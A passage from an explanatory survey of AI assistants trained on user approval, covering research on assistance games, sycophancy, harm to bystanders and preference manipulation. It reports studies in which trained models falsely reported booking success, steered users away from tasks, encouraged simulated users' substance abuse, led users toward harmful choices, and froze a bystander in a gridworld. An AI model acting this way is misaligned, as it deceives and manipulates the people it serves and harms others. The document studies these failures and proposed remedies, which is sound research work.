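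Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced some harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the assistant switched from falsely reporting success to steering users away from booking. The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour if it earns approval, but because all the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users would reward it.

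At least one real failure of this kind has since occurred. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models overly flattering.

Ratings may be a smaller cause of flattery than researchers once assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure flattery and excessive agreement in three open models after each stage of training. Training on preferred responses increased these tendencies in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the responses people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occur where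 agreement is appropriate. Neither result rules out the effect Williams and colleagues found after repeated training on ratings from users who rewarded harmful responses.

People's reactions to a more accurate assistant show why approval is a risky substitute for success. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether one model, given different instructions, kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree strongly.

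In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these assistants, and in another, 198 people used one for feedback on emails. Participants in both rated the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A developer who selected assistants by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate one. But people did not rate the flattering assistants higher than the one with no special instructions, so the ratings were no reason to add flattery. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between assistants.

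### When helping one person holds back another

Even a perfect measure of the partner's success doesn't account for effects on other people. The previous section described training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, or influence over what happens later. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a bystander.

Their simulation takes place on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and an assistant can move boxes to clear or block a path. The researchers train the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal it has inferred. They count how often the bystander ends up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random.

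| What the assistant can do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason either to harm the bystander or to avoid harming it. In some layouts it stayed on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user.

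The last row shows how much the exact objective matters. An assistant pursuing the user's goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant pursuing the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random.

These percentages depend on comparing the assistant with a random assistant rather than with no assistant. A random assistant can also block a passage or freeze the bystander, so some layouts that don't count as harmful may still leave the bystander worse off than with no assistant.

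The researchers then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which each person had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. An earlier conference abstract, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner's *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), had presented such objectives as a way to empower one person without harming another, but the later results show that they can leave the user worse off.

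### Putting a price on harm

The joint objective gives both people equal weight. A more general method is to subtract a penalty for harm from the partner's gain:

score = gain to the partner − λ × harm to others

where λ is the weight on harm. Suppose option A is worth 10 to the partner and costs a bystander 6, while option B is worth 7 and costs nobody anything. A scores 10 − 6λ and B always scores 7.

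| Weight on harm (λ) | Option A | Option B | Assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | B |

The assistant chooses B once λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 1, a point of harm to the bystander counts as much as a point of gain to the partner, so the assistant maximizes their combined total. A lower weight can make it choose A even though the partner and bystander would be better off overall with B.

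Too high a weight is also a problem, because the assistant will give up a large benefit to prevent a small harm, as a strong agent does when it weights its partner's reward too heavily. As Yang and colleagues point out, no ground truth determines whom to prioritize, so experiments can show the effects of each weight but cannot identify the right one.

The assistant must also find out how large the harm is, and people may have a reason to exaggerate. At λ = 0.4, A scores 7.6 and wins. If the bystander claims to lose 8 instead of 6, A's score falls to 6.8 and B wins. The partner could then make A win again by claiming that A is worth 11.

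*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with several people who want different things from one robot. The people first choose arms of a slot machine to show what they prefer, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Someone who misrepresents their preferences has to pull a worse arm, which reduces the incentive to mislead. This protection is missing when people only state how much they would gain or lose.

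### A partner with a harmful goal

In these examples, harm is a side effect of something legitimate. A partner may also want to cause harm, and an assistance game gives the robot no reason to refuse. If θ assigns a high reward to damaging a neighbour's property, the best robot works this out quickly and helps. Better inference makes the robot more dangerous. Increasing the partner's empowerment does too, because empowerment doesn't depend on what the partner does with their influence.

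A penalty does not reliably solve this. If the partner values the damage at 20 and the neighbour loses 15, the score at λ = 1 is still positive. A designer could raise λ, but a partner who wanted the damage even more could outweigh the larger penalty. A designer could also give no credit for satisfaction that comes from another person's loss. The assistant would then have to know why the partner wants something, which is often harder to infer than what they want.

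When the goal harms only the partner, there is no bystander to include in the penalty. In Williams and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, some simulated users wanted encouragement for substance abuse, and the model learned to provide it because training rewarded giving these users what they asked for. Asking them more about their wishes would not have removed the conflict between those wishes and their health.

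Sometimes the harmful wish depends on a mistake. Someone may want to put all their savings into an investment because they believe it is safe. Pointing out the risk helps them keep their money safe, which is what they want. *Position* describes a more serious version, in which users were unsure about unusual experiences and chatbots kept affirming their interpretations. According to family members who read the conversations, some users took ordinary supportive language as confirmation that they were right. Suggesting a more mundane explanation might have been less welcome but more useful. Correcting a mistake doesn't resolve the conflict if the person understands the risk and still wants to go ahead.

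### Changing what the partner wants

An assistance game assumes that θ never changes. If θ can change, the assistant can also raise its reward by making the partner want something easier.

Suppose someone wants to learn the violin. With the assistant's help, they have a 40% chance of learning to play well, which they value at 1. The assistant could instead persuade them to prefer watching concerts, which it can arrange 95% of the time. Before being persuaded, they would value watching at only 0.1.

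| Preferences used for the score | Help with the violin | Change the preference |
|---|---|---|
| The person's original preferences | 0.40 | 0.095 |
| The person's preferences afterwards | 0.40 | 0.95 |

A reward based on the person's final satisfaction favours changing their preferences. Basing it on their original preferences prevents this, but if the person tries the violin and discovers that they dislike it, the assistant would have a reason to keep them practising.

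The designer would have to distinguish between a preference that changed because the person learned something and one that the assistant changed because the new preference was easier to satisfy. A rule against all influence would be too strict, since teaching and honest advice also change what people choose.

In a similar case from Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Those who did it enjoyed it and then rated the assistant higher. Training made the assistant much more likely to lead users to the harmful choice. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and it showed a change in users' decisions but not in their underlying preferences. It does show that measuring reward after a decision can create an incentive for an assistant to influence that decision.

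In Naveed and Fain's study with real people, the assistant's style had no significant effect on how often participants changed their opinions on policy. Each conversation lasted at most seven turns, and none of the assistants had been trained to change anyone's mind. Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accurate assistant than after talking to the ordinary one. Losing confidence can be good for someone who was too sure of a contested claim, so a designer could not simply penalize every such loss.

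### Penalties, limits and outside checks

A penalty suits harms that are measurable and that people would accept for a large enough benefit. For example, it allows the assistant to delay a bystander by a minute to save the partner an hour, which may be reasonable. A hard limit is better for harms that no benefit to the partner should justify. If the designer forbids any option that harms a bystander by more than 5, the assistant cannot choose A, whether A is worth 10 or 1,000 to the partner.

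A limit alone does not discourage harm just below it. The assistant can still choose an option that harms the bystander by 4.9, and without a penalty it has no reason to prefer one that harms them by 1. It could also choose the 4.9 option repeatedly unless the limit covers total harm. Designers can combine the two methods by limiting severe harms and penalizing those below the limit.

Both depend on detecting the harm. Williams and colleagues' filter limited what the model could learn from, but in the booking task the model learned a behaviour that the filter usually missed. Limiting the assistant's actions, for example by removing its ability to freeze the bystander, does not depend on judging each case. But the simpler assistants in the grid experiment still blocked people by moving boxes, so removing the most obvious means of harm may leave others.

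The best remedy for misleading approval is to check the outcome in a way the partner does not control. Wen and colleagues trained another version of their models on whether responses were truly correct. These models gave more correct responses, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest scoring a coding assistant with tests the user cannot see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user had not noticed.

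An outside check protects only what it measures, though. A program can pass every test of its function and still collect people's data without their consent. A check on the user's success would also reward an assistant for competently completing a harmful task. For advice about a career or a relationship, the outcome may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether it was good. Developers would then have to rely on someone's judgement, and Williams and colleagues' results show that a language model is not always a reliable judge.

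### Whose judgement counts

One objection to all three remedies is that they replace the partner's judgement with the designer's, because the designer chooses the weight on harm, the limit and the test. An assistant that refuses a legal but risky plan, or keeps disagreeing with someone who has already heard its argument, may be putting the designer's values ahead of the partner's interests.

The objection is weakest when the harm falls on people other than the partner. In the choice between A and B, the partner has no special authority over how much the bystander's loss should count. A designer who leaves out the penalty is also making a judgement, because that sets the weight at zero. Giving the bystander some influence over the weight would be fairer, although Fickinger and colleagues show that this can reward people for misrepresenting their interests.

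Outside checks can sometimes enforce the partner's own judgement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own studies gave the accurate assistant lower ratings. These were different groups, but the contrast suggests that what someone wants on reflection can differ from what they reward during a conversation. A programmer could define success by writing tests before an assistant starts work, and the designer could enforce those tests later, when the programmer might be tempted to accept a plausible but faulty program.

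This solution is less useful when only the partner is at risk and they understand the risk. The partner could choose in advance how firmly the assistant should object, but they might later change their mind for good reasons. If the assistant follows the earlier instruction, it overrides what the partner wants now. But if it follows the later one, the earlier instruction doesn't protect the partner from an assistant that has learned to change people's minds.
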